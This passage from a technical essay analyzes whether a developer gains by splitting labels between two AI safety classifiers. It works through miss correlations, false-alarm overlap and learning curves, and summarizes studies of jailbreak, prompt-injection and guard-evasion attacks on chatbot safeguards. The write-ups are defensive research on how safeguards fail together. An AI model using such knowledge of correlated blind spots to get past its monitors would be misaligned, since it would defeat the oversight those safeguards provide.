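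The image experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues allows a rough check on real networks. They counted a pair as failing only if both networks named the wrong class. On handwritten letters, networks that shared their training data misclassified about 8.9% of images, and networks with separate data about 10.3%. These error rates give a ρ* of 0.84. The measured correlation was 0.58, so the separate-data pair failed on about 6.4% of images. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the error rates were 27.8% and 33.8%, which gives a ρ* of 0.73. The measured correlation was about 0.65, so the separate-data pair failed on about 26% of images, only slightly below the 27.8% error rate with shared data.

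This check assumes that the networks with shared data had twice as many training images each. The paper is unclear on this, because it says every network trained on half of the data, which would leave the difference in accuracy unexplained. If the networks with shared data also had only half, a network trained on all of the data would probably beat them, and the pair's lead would shrink or disappear.

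### How steep are learning curves for harmful content?

For harmful content, rough values of b come from the probe experiments by Wu and Wei. No single exponent describes their curves, but any two points on a measured curve give a local one. If the error falls from E₁ to E₂ as the labels increase from n₁ to n₂, then

b = ln(E₁/E₂) / ln(n₂/n₁).

For example, one probe needed 1,400 labels to reach an error of 0.10 and 28,000 to reach 0.05. Halving the error took twenty times as many labels, so b is ln 2/ln 20, or 0.23.

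The table applies this formula to four of their tasks. In "general harm", the probe has to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with almost the same wording. The jailbreak task wraps such requests in text that pushes a model to comply, and the prompt-injection task hides them in data that an AI agent reads. In "policy violation", the probe has to detect whether a text breaks a given clause of a policy. The last column shows what ρ* would be if the same exponent held for a classifier with a 5% miss rate.

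| Task and size of the underlying model | Fall in error | Labels needed | Local b | ρ* if p₁ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.15 to 0.10 | 3,200 to 560,000 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| General harm, 3 billion | 0.10 to 0.05 | 1,400 to 28,000 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| General harm, 72 billion | 0.10 to 0.05 | 120 to 790 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak, 32 billion | 0.15 to 0.10 | 4,200 to 29,000 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
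| Prompt injection, 72 billion | 0.10 to 0.05 | 1,300 to 83,000 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Policy violation, 72 billion | 0.15 to 0.10 | 2,800 to 88,000 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Most of the exponents on these tasks lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Where the range of labels includes 10,000 to 20,000, they are all below the 0.3 used in the running example, so 0.3 is if anything slightly unfavorable to the pair. But the exponent can be much larger on other tasks. On one that asked the 32-billion-parameter model to distinguish true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.15 to 0.10 between 6,800 and 9,900 labels, which gives a b of about 1.1. Where error falls this fast, the correlation between misses would have to be below about 0.4 for splitting the budget to help.

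The evidence is weaker for misses at a fixed threshold. Wu and Wei also fitted their curves to the miss rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the curves typically differed from the measurements by 2 to 6 percentage points. That supports the general shape of the curves, but it isn't precise enough to determine b for a classifier that misses only 5%, because the gap is about as large as the miss rate itself.

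Training a probe also leaves the underlying model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning a guard model changes it. *Harm is not Universal* (2026), a study of toxicity in different online communities, includes fine-tuned models but gives no exponent. It reports that more training data improved detection in one community and made no noticeable difference in another. The test sets contained only 120 and 141 unsafe examples. If a classifier misses a fifth of 120 examples, the 95% margin of error on its miss rate is about seven percentage points either way, so the test could miss a gradual improvement.

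Some other text classifiers stop improving early. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (2026) reports 600 labels as the practical threshold for near-optimal performance on medical documents. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains a classifier to detect harmfulness from how a probe's score changes while a model reasons. That classifier improves steeply up to a few thousand examples and hardly at all after that, but its task is easier than a guard model's because the probe was already trained on its own labels to recognize harm.

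Easy data can also make a curve look flatter than it will be in use. Wu and Wei found that probes on several public safety datasets were already near their ceiling with 32 labels. On many such datasets, a classifier can predict the label from the words alone. A developer who measured b on one of them would get a value near zero and conclude that almost any second classifier is worth splitting the labels for.

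### A flat curve can come with a high correlation

The formula for ρ* treats b and ρ as separate quantities, but the cause of a flat curve may also make the two classifiers miss the same texts. In a simple model, there are many kinds of harm, and a classifier catches a kind only if its training data included at least one example of it. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the share of unmastered situations falls exponentially with the number of examples if all kinds are equally common, but can fall as a power law if a few kinds are common and a long tail of others is rare. When the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), with s above 1, the exponent b is (s − 1)/s. An exponent of 0.3 corresponds to an s of about 1.43.

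When the labels are split in half, the pair of classifiers misses as much as the single one, whatever the frequencies of the different kinds of harm. A kind with frequency w is absent from all n labels with probability (1 − w)^n. It is absent from one half with probability (1 − w)^(n/2), and from both halves with that probability squared, which is again (1 − w)^n. The flat curve raises ρ*, but the two halves lack many of the same rare kinds, which raises ρ to exactly the same value. In the running example, both would be 0.80.

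Real classifiers can break this tie in either direction. If a classifier needs two examples to learn a kind of harm, splitting does worse, because both classifiers miss a kind that has one example in each half, while a single classifier trained on all the labels learns it. If the two classifiers also miss some texts of kinds they have seen, but for different reasons, the pair does better. The case for splitting therefore needs both a low b and evidence that the two classifiers' misses come from something other than gaps that both sets of labels share.

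### What changes for rare harms

Wu and Wei's datasets are built so that half of the examples are harmful or violate a policy. The share is much smaller in ordinary traffic. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) used 34,946 prompt-response pairs for training, and only 3.6% were harmful. Plain fine-tuning worked poorly on such unbalanced data, so the training procedure repeated harmful pairs or dropped harmless ones until 20% were harmful. Repeating pairs adds no new harmful content, though. A budget of 20,000 labels with the same 3.6% share would contain 720 harmful examples, or about 360 per classifier if split evenly between two.

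*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), a chest X-ray study, fits its learning curves to the number of images that show the disease, not the total number of images. If a safety classifier is similarly limited by its harmful examples, 20,000 labels with 720 harmful ones would train it about as well as a balanced set of 1,440. Learning curves can be steeper at small label counts. For general harm on a 7-billion-parameter model, Wu and Wei's figures give a b of 0.40 between 330 and 920 labels but only 0.23 between 920 and 19,000. For a classifier with a 5% miss rate, raising b from 0.23 to 0.40 lowers ρ* from 0.84 to 0.74. A classifier trained on so few harmful examples would probably also miss more than 5%, which would lower ρ* further.

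With very few examples the curve flattens again, since Wu and Wei's probes all started near chance. This kind of flatness doesn't help the pair, because both classifiers would be poor, and two that miss nearly everything add little to each other.

The number of examples is also not a reliable guide to b for each kind of harm. *EduBehaviors* (2026), which classifies utterances in educational dialogues, finds that some categories need more training examples than others to be predicted accurately, even when they appear equally often in the data. The same is probably true of harms. A developer who worries mainly about one rare harm should estimate p₁ and p₂ on that harm, since averages over all harmful texts will mostly reflect the common harms.

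### What the calculation assumes

A developer who already has labels doesn't need b, because they can measure p₂ and p₁ directly by training one classifier on half the labels and another on all of them. But small errors in these measurements can change ρ* a lot. If p₁ is 5% and p₂ is only known to lie between 5.5% and 7%, ρ* could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.69. A developer who hasn't bought the labels yet has to extrapolate from smaller training sets, which adds to the uncertainty.

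The formula also assumes that the labels are split evenly, that the two resulting classifiers are equally accurate and that a label costs the same for either one. An uneven split, different label prices or an error floor would change the miss rates that go into the formula.

Using one ρ for all harmful inputs is also a simplification. The pair can do better than the single classifier on a whole test set and still do worse on the fraud in the earlier example, where even the single classifier misses 70%. If that fraud later becomes more common, the single classifier can become the better option overall, even though the classifiers haven't changed.

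The formula also doesn't apply to inputs designed to get past the classifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that the joint miss rate describes two safeguards reading the same inputs and doesn't predict how successful an adversary attacking the whole system will be.

All these values of ρ* are too high if the pair raises more false alarms than the single classifier, because they leave out the difference. In the running example, the pair flags up to 2% of harmless texts, against 1% for the single classifier. If the developer can accept 2%, the single classifier's threshold could also be lowered to that rate, and it would then miss fewer than 5% of harmful texts. If the developer can't, both members of the pair need higher thresholds, and each will miss more than 6.2%. The true break-even correlation is therefore below 0.80, unless the two classifiers raise exactly the same false alarms.

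## What changes when the total false-alarm rate is fixed?

The break-even correlation of 0.80 doesn't account for the pair's extra false alarms. To correct it, we have to compare the two options when they block the same total share of harmless texts. The total matters because a nurse whose harmless question about overdoses is blocked gets no answer, whichever classifier blocked it.

A more accurate classifier can reduce misses without adding false alarms, and so can a pair of classifiers that make different mistakes. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for a company that sells guardrails, hypothesize in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that any attempt to let less harm through will make a system less useful or less convenient. That is true of moving a threshold, but not necessarily of these two changes.

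### The running example at equal false-alarm rates

To calculate how misses change with the threshold, we use the standard model of scores from signal-detection theory. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for harmless texts and mean d for harmful texts. The separation, d, measures how well the classifier tells the two apart. At a threshold t, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − d), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

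A false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a threshold of 2.33. The single classifier misses 5% of harmful texts at that threshold, which gives it a d of 3.97. Each half-budget classifier misses 6.2%, so its d is 3.87.

Now suppose the two half-budget classifiers never raise a false alarm on the same text. To keep the total at 1%, each can block only 0.5% of harmless texts. That raises the threshold to 2.58 and each classifier's miss rate to 9.8%. If the misses are independent, J is about 1%, still only a fifth of what the single classifier lets through. But the break-even correlation drops sharply:

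ρ* = (0.05/0.098 − 0.098) / (1 − 0.098) ≈ 0.46.

The result is similar if the developer accepts 2% false alarms instead. The pair can then keep its original thresholds, but the single classifier can lower its threshold to 2.05, where it misses 2.8%, and ρ* is 0.41.

Weak classifiers lose more from the stricter thresholds. For a classifier with the error rates Hu measured for Llama Guard 3 8B (34.5% misses and 4.8% false alarms), ρ* was 0.67 when false alarms were ignored. If the pair's total false-alarm rate must stay at 4.8%, each half-budget classifier has a miss rate of about 55%, and ρ* falls to about 0.18.

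These figures assume no overlap between the two classifiers' false alarms. Let s be the share of one classifier's false alarms that the other also raises. If each has a false-alarm rate of f, the pair blocks a fraction f(2 − s) of harmless texts, so each classifier's rate can be 1%/(2 − s) when the total is fixed at 1%.

| Share of false alarms in common, s | False-alarm rate of each classifier | Miss rate of each classifier | ρ* |
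|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 0.57% | 9.0% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.67% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.80% | 7.2% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1.00% | 6.2% | 0.80 |

The top row applies to independent false alarms, because at these rates only about one in 200 would coincide by chance. If the false alarms coincide completely, the second classifier adds no new ones, and ρ* returns to 0.80. Under the either-flags rule, a developer therefore wants two classifiers that miss different harmful texts but block the same harmless ones.

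Requiring both classifiers to flag a text before blocking it reverses these preferences. If false alarms are independent, each classifier can flag 10% of harmless texts, because both will flag only 1%. At that low threshold, each misses 0.5% of harmful texts and the pair misses up to 1%, about the same as the either-flags pair with independent misses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which combines two monitors of a language model, likewise says that blocking on either flag helps when the monitors miss different things, while requiring both flags helps when they raise different false alarms.

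### Averaging the scores

Under the either-flags rule, it makes no difference how close a score is to the threshold. With thresholds at 2.58, the rule allows a text that scores 2.5 on both classifiers, although only about one harmless text in 26,000 would score that high on both if the classifiers' scores were independent. It blocks a text that scores 2.6 on one and 0 on the other. A rule that averages the two scores and applies a single threshold would reverse both decisions.

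Let r be the correlation between the two classifiers' scores among harmless texts, and assume it is the same among harmful ones. The average score still differs by d between the two groups, but its variance is only (1 + r)/2. Dividing d by the new standard deviation gives the effective separation of the pair:

d·√(2/(1 + r)).

The formula comes from research on people rather than classifiers. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) studied how well an ideal group could detect a signal by combining its members' observations. *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995) gives their general formula, which reduces to the one above for two equally good observers. Hays also tested students who judged displays of gauges, alone and in groups. As the theory predicts, groups were more accurate when they were larger and less accurate when their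 members' information was correlated.

In the running example, the averaged pair beats the single classifier if 3.87 × √(2/(1 + r)) is larger than 3.97, which is true for r below about 0.90. For the classifier with Llama Guard 3's error rates, r must be below about 0.62.

The next table compares the two rules in the running example when both pairs block 1% of harmless texts. The single classifier misses 5%.

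| Correlation of scores, r | Resulting miss correlation, ρ, under the either-flags rule | Pair's misses, either-flags rule | Pair's misses, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Averaging is better in every row, though the advantage is small when the scores are highly correlated. The 0.1% in the top row is probably too optimistic. It depends on the extreme tails of the normal distribution, and real classifiers sometimes give a harmful text a very low score.

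The table also shows that r and ρ are on different scales. Two scores can be close together and still fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so a score correlation (r) of 0.8 produces a miss correlation (ρ) of only 0.50. The either-flags pair ties with the single classifier at an r of about 0.83 (a ρ of about 0.55). A developer who measured an r of 0.8 and compared it with a ρ* of 0.46 would reject a pair that, in this model, beats the single classifier under both rules.

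Calculating r separately for harmful and harmless texts is also important. If half of a test set is harmful, the scores of the two half-budget classifiers will have an overall correlation of 0.79 even when r is zero, because both classifiers give harmful texts higher scores.

### When averaging fails

Averaging works badly when one classifier can't recognize a kind of harm. The harmful request may be inside an image that a text classifier can't read, or it may use slang that appears in only one of the two training sets. The classifier that misses the harm then gives the input a low score, which pulls down the average.

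Suppose one half-budget classifier detects such a harm with the usual d of 3.87 and the other has a d of zero. Averaging misses 34% of these inputs if r is zero and 54% if r is 0.5. The either-flags rule misses at most 9.8%, because the classifier that detects the harm can block the input even if the other doesn't flag it.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports a similar problem in experiments on pairs of people, in which one member of each pair saw noisier images than the other. The pairs' joint decisions were significantly worse than those of the better member alone in one of two conditions, and no worse in the other.

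In theory, the solution is to give more weight to the better detector. Hays gives the ideal weights, but they depend on how sensitive each detector is to the particular signal. If one classifier is better at recognizing fraud and the other at recognizing threats, no fixed pair of weights is ideal for both kinds of harm, and the developer doesn't know in advance which kind a text contains.

Research on visual search suggests that the either-flags rule is the better choice when only one of the classifiers can recognize a harm. With equal thresholds, the rule is equivalent to comparing the higher score with the threshold. In visual search, going by the strongest response is a good strategy when a target can appear in any one of several places, and *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* finds that it remains optimal when the noise is correlated across places. A harm that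 only one classifier can recognize is similar, since the useful signal is in one score and the developer doesn't know which.

The developer can also combine the two rules. In the example, the average could block 0.8% of harmless texts, and each classifier could block another 0.1% on its own when its score is very high. If r is 0.5, the pair misses at most 2.0% of ordinary harmful texts, compared with 1.6% for averaging alone. For the harm that one classifier can't recognize, the miss rate falls from 54% to at most 22%.

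### How far false alarms overlap in practice

The lowest overlap comes from a benchmark in computer security. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) had five language models look for signs of an attack in logs of computer activity. On the raw logs, the models raised 37 distinct false alarms, 36 of which were raised by just one model each. Two classifiers with so little overlap would have a ρ* close to 0.46.

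But the figure may not apply to safety classifiers. In three of the four tasks, the models had to pick out individual events from thousands of log lines, so two models could easily flag different events in the same logs. A chatbot's filter makes one decision about each text, so two filters could agree more often.

Anand and colleagues also found more agreement on processed logs, which condense the same kind of activity into fewer lines. On these logs, 350 false alarms were each raised by only one or two of the five models, but 19 were each raised by at least four. In 18 of those 19 cases, the models' explanations relied heavily on suspicious-looking names, such as a harmless file called "login_keys_64bit.bat".

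When two models both have high false-alarm rates, some of their false alarms must overlap. On one task with 145 harmless pieces of log, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 115 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116, so both must have flagged at least 86 of the same pieces. That overlap isn't evidence of a shared cause, because two independent models with the same rates would both flag about 92.

For comparison, each case in breast-cancer screening gets a single decision. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* describes a study of 3,183 screening exams in which an AI tool and the radiologists each raised false alarms on just under 10%. Both raised a false alarm on 71 of the 541 exams that had one, so they shared about 23% of each reader's false alarms. If their false alarms had been independent, they would have shared about 10%. In the running example, a 23% overlap would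 give a ρ* of about 0.5.

Benign calcifications were the most common findings that only the AI tool flagged, whereas radiologists more often flagged masses. Two text classifiers probably have more in common than a radiologist and an AI tool, so I would treat 23% as a low estimate for them.

Guard models seem to share some causes of false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attacks on language models. Granite's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. The rate rose from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0% to 2.7% for Llama Guard 4, but those increases come from only four and three false alarms. Two guards that react to the same words will tend to block the same prompts, although these rates don't show how often that happened. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, so not every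 guard is sensitive to these words.

The false refusals also overlapped somewhat in the stack of seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested. Combining the safeguards' separate refusals gave a false-refusal rate of 0.60, compared with 0.81 if the refusals had been independent.

False alarms that an attacker provokes may overlap much less between classifiers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses an attack that makes tiny changes to harmless images until a guard blocks them, so that legitimate users lose access to the service. The changed images fooled other guards only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The attacker needs full access to the guard's weights, but under the either-flags rule, the weights of one of the two classifiers are enough.

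### What the overlap means for a developer

None of these measurements compares two safety classifiers trained on separate labels, so they don't show where such a pair would fall between 0.46 and 0.80. The screening study and the security benchmark suggest it would fall in the lower half. Two classifiers built on the same model might overlap more, especially if both have learned to treat the same words as suspicious.

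The difference can decide whether splitting the labels is worthwhile. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.58 between image classifiers. A split pair with that miss correlation would easily beat the single classifier under the original limit of 0.80. At equal false-alarm rates, it would win only if the two classifiers shared at least about half of their false alarms. With the 23% overlap from the screening study, it would lose under the either-flags rule.

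Making the classifiers more alike to increase the overlap in their false alarms isn't a reliable solution, because they will probably also miss more of the same harmful texts. In the model where their scores are equally correlated on harmful and harmless texts, raising that correlation, r, from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the shared false alarms, which allows lower thresholds, but the pair's misses still rise from 3.0% to 4.8%.

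A developer can measure the overlap with fairly little labeling by running both classifiers on ordinary traffic and having annotators review only the texts that either one flags. At a total false-alarm rate of 1%, 10,000 harmless texts will yield about 100 false alarms. The developer should then measure ρ at the thresholds the pair will use, since stricter thresholds change which harmful texts each classifier misses.

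The traffic also has to resemble what the system will receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe to block 1% of a collection of general instructions, then tested it on harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. The system left 26% of these prompts unanswered with the probe and 8% without it.

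## Do separate labels make two classifiers miss different things?

The main reason to expect the split pair's miss correlation, ρ, to stay below the break-even point is that the two classifiers learn from separate labels. But theory from software engineering suggests that separate labels help less than one might hope. Some harmful texts are hard for almost any classifier, so two classifiers will tend to miss the same texts even if their developers share nothing.

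### Why independent classifiers miss the same texts

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for programs, and Littlewood and colleagues explain the model in their review of software diversity. To apply it here, we consider all the classifiers that one way of working could produce, depending on which texts happen to enter the training set and which annotators label them. The difficulty of a harmful text x, written θ(x), is the chance that a classifier produced this way misses it. The average of θ(x) over all harmful texts is the miss rate, p.

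Suppose the developer produces two such classifiers independently. For a particular text x, knowing whether the first one misses it doesn't help to predict whether the second will, so both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful texts gives

J = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty across texts. It is zero only if every text is equally hard. Otherwise J is larger than p², even though nothing connects the two classifiers. Comparing this with the earlier formula for J gives

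ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

For example, suppose 10% of harmful texts are hard, and each classifier misses 53% of the hard ones and 1% of the easy ones. Each classifier's overall miss rate is then 6.2%, the same as for the half-budget classifiers in the running example. But 28% of the hard texts and almost none of the easy ones get past both classifiers, so J is 2.8% instead of 0.4%, and ρ is 0.42. J is higher because 85% of the first classifier's misses are hard texts, and the second classifier misses more than half of those.

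ρ rises as the misses concentrate on a few hard texts. In the next table, each classifier misses 6.2% of all harmful texts, and all of its misses are hard texts.

| Share of harmful texts that are hard | Miss rate on hard texts | Both miss (J) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 20% | 31% | 1.9% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 62% | 3.8% | 0.59 |
| 7.6% | 81% | 5.0% | 0.80 |
| 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% | 1 |

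In the fourth row, the pair misses as many harmful texts as the single classifier if we ignore false alarms. With the stricter thresholds that keep total false alarms at 1%, each half-budget classifier misses 9.8% of harmful texts. The pair then already ties with the single classifier when 19% of harmful texts are hard and each half-budget classifier misses about half of those.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that nobody can normally estimate θ(x) for a program, because that would take many independently written versions. Classifiers take less work to produce, so a developer can split an existing labeled set into ten parts, train a small classifier on each, and count how many of them miss each test text. But these classifiers will be weaker than the ones the developer plans to use, and if one team labeled all ten parts, the counts can't show what a second team's labels would change.

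### Two methods with different weaknesses

In the first model, both versions come from the same way of working. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance:

J = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance can be small or, unlike a variance, even negative if the texts that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

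The hard texts in the example above, 10% of the total, could be split evenly between coded drug slang and investment fraud. If classifiers built with method A miss 96% of the slang and 10% of the fraud, and those built with method B miss 10% of the slang and 96% of the fraud, each classifier still misses 6.2% of harmful texts overall. Two classifiers built with method A both miss the same 4.7% of harmful texts (J), and ρ is 0.74. With one classifier from each method, J is 1.0% and ρ is 0.10.

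A negative correlation would add little to that. When each classifier misses 6.2%, ρ can't fall below about −0.07, and going from zero to that minimum only lowers J from 0.4% to zero. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance for the Knight-Leveson programs and a negative one for programs from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues describe as a rather contrived case.

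If pairs built with either of the two methods alone perform equally well, a mixed pair performs at least as well, by the Cauchy-Schwarz argument from the fault-finding research. But mixing in a much weaker method can make the pair worse, even if its misses are uncorrelated with its partner's. For instance, if a classifier that misses half of all harmful texts at random replaces one of the two classifiers in the first example, J rises from 2.8% to 3.1%.

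### What a second team or a second guideline changes

The first model applies when the developer recruits and trains both labeling teams in the same way and gives them the same guidelines. The second applies when the teams follow separate guidelines, because these amount to two methods. It also applies when teams differ systematically under the same guidelines, for instance if fraud investigators label one set and youth workers label the other.

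Under the first model, a second team still has some value compared with one team that labels both training sets. Suppose that 4% of harmful texts are threats in a particular dialect, and that a classifier misses all of them if its labeling team can't read the dialect and none otherwise. The expected share of harmful texts that both classifiers miss for this reason depends on how common the blind spot is among teams:

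| Share of teams with the blind spot | One team labels both sets | Two separate teams |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 100% | 4% | 4% |

In general, the gain from a second labeling team is the variance between teams in the chance of missing a text, averaged over all harmful texts. A second team gives no gain on mistakes that every team makes.

Separate guidelines can help with those mistakes if the original guidelines cause them. But a developer who knows that the guidelines omit a type of fraud can add it, which is much cheaper than building a second classifier. A second set of guidelines is mainly useful against omissions that nobody has noticed, and only if its writers don't carry them over from the first set.

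Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, favor introducing differences between programs as early as possible, because even mature organizations have weaker defenses against errors in the early stages. In labeling, writing the guidelines is an early stage. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that two specifications must stay equivalent in what they require, and that this gets harder with every revision. Two sets of labeling guidelines would have the same problem whenever the developer's policy changes.

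Choosing annotators for their personalities looks less promising. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments showed no benefit from combining people with different personal characteristics, although combining different techniques did help.

### Shared instructions in programming experiments

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) illustrates how shared instructions can cause faults in independently developed programs. *PODS* (Bishop, Esp and colleagues, 1986) describes how three teams separately wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor when its power gets too high. The researchers then ran the programs against each other to find the remaining faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that the teams worked in England, Norway and Finland, with experienced programmers and good quality control. The comparison found no design faults, and every remaining fault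 came from something that the common requirements specification left out or stated ambiguously.

Even so, most of these faults weren't shared. Five appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the specification differently, and two appeared in two programs. An ambiguous instruction can therefore lead to different mistakes, which is encouraging for separate labeling teams. However, the comparison could only reveal faults that made the programs disagree, so it would have missed any requirement that all three teams misread in the same way. Checking where two labeling teams or two classifiers disagree would likewise miss the mistakes they share.

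Quality control can also increase the share of mistakes that come from the instructions. Bishop reports another experiment with three reactor programs, in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 10 of the 18 remaining faults were specification faults, because testing had caught most of the others. Checking labels probably has a similar effect. A second annotator who checks every label will catch most careless mistakes, but will repeat the first annotator's mistake if both follow the same faulty rule.

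Improving the specification worked better in some later experiments. In one flight-control project, the organizers had a procedure for correcting the specification and sending the corrections to every team, and no specification faults remained after acceptance testing. The testing was also far more extensive than before, so the procedure may not be the only reason.

Labeling teams could also lose some of their independence by sharing a running list of questions and answers. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar risk in an experiment where the coordinators sent every programmer's question, with its answer, to all the teams. This could spread one programmer's view of the problem to the others. They recommend that managers send out formal corrections that don't reveal the asker's reasoning.

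### Seven safeguards around one chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how strongly the failures of real chatbot safeguards correlate. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot model: a guard model, two probes, a filter for improbable wording, a check for unusual tokens, an instruction that primes the chatbot to refuse, and a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. Of the safeguards that learn from data, only the two probes share any training data.

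An automated attack tried to get the chatbot to carry out 100 harmful behaviors, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it three times for each safeguard. They distinguish three estimands, which are quantities that a study sets out to estimate:

- Behavior-level co-vulnerability is whether the same behaviors get past two safeguards when the attacker adapts the prompt to each one.
- Prompt-level co-failure is whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt. This corresponds to ρ in the formula for J.
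- The assembled-stack residual is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards together.

For the first estimand, they needed to know how much correlation the attack produces by itself, so they ran it three times against the chatbot with no safeguard. The attack's success on each behavior had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. This is a simple case of the Eckhardt-Lee effect, in which separate runs correlate because some behaviors are easier to obtain than others. The attack succeeded about 74% of the time, so two runs would both succeed on about 55% of behaviors if their outcomes were independent. A correlation of 0.62 raises that to about 67%.

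The 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair was distinguishable from two runs of the attack without any safeguard, which had a correlation of 0.62. Five pairs were above 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates behind that figure.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then adjusted for difficulty, measured by how easily the unprotected chatbot produced each behavior. This cut the average correlation among these 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. A statistical model of the same data attributes 83% of the correlation to difficulty. The 71% reduction doesn't hold generally, since it was only 34% for a second chatbot, Llama-2-7b-chat, and 48% for a second kind of attack on Vicuna.

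In this study, difficulty means how easily the chatbot itself misbehaves. Five of the six safeguards other than the guard model left the attack about as successful as it was without them. When two safeguards block almost nothing, their misses depend mostly on how the chatbot itself responds, so they will be correlated whatever data the safeguards learned from. Two classifiers that each catch 94% of harmful texts could behave quite differently, so the study doesn't show that most of the correlation between any two safety classifiers comes from difficulty.

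The same problem limits what we can learn from the two probes about shared training data. They had the highest correlation of any pair, both before adjusting for difficulty (0.65) and after (0.27). But the next-highest adjusted correlation was 0.26, and neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the attack had adapted to it on Vicuna.

The guard model's low correlations with the other safeguards, 0.01 to 0.11, don't show that they miss different attacks. The guard let through only 3% of attacks, while the others let through most of them. With such different miss rates, the correlation can't get much above 0.1, even if the other safeguard fails every time the guard does. The guard and the wording filter had a correlation of 0.11, about the highest possible, so the filter was almost useless as a backup. A developer whose two classifiers have very different miss rates should therefore look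 at J itself, or at the share of one classifier's misses that the other catches.

The second estimand, the correlation between two classifiers' misses on shared prompts, ranged from 0.02 to 1. It was 1 for the wording filter and one of the probes because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The guard blocked 786 and missed only 14, too few to measure its correlation with any other classifier precisely.

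For the third estimand, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six safeguards without the guard as one system. The attack succeeded on 57% of behaviors, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. In separate attacks, 47% of behaviors had got past all six, so combining the safeguards helped less than half as much as expected. With the guard included, the system left 83% of harmless prompts unanswered, more than the 60% expected from the safeguards' separate refusals. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's answer, which changes the text the others receive. Two classifiers that only read the same text don't interfere with each other in this way, so the formula for J still applies to them.

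The guard itself let through 3% under the first kind of attack and 19% under the second, even though the second made about a thirtieth as many attempts.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A developer could also build the two classifiers on language models from different companies, or use two such models as annotators, though the models may share much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would agree 33% of the time. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

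These percentages can't be converted into ρ, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while ρ depends on how often both are wrong. A filter can be wrong about a harmful text only by letting it through, so two filters that both miss a text always give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions. When two models had average accuracy and came from different companies, their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But the study measured errors against human ratings, and when a human rating is wrong, every model's error shifts in the same direction, so the figure may overstate how much the models have in common. Mistakes in the test labels can inflate a measured ρ for safety classifiers in the same way.

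*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three language models on 568 questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens, even if 70% was the best possible forecast.

A measure used by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is closer to ρ. It builds on error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

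k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For two filters with the same miss rate p, the observed agreement on harmful texts is 1 − 2p + 2J and the chance agreement is 1 − 2p + 2p². So k = (J − p²)/(p(1 − p)), which equals ρ. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to multiple-choice questions and applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers.

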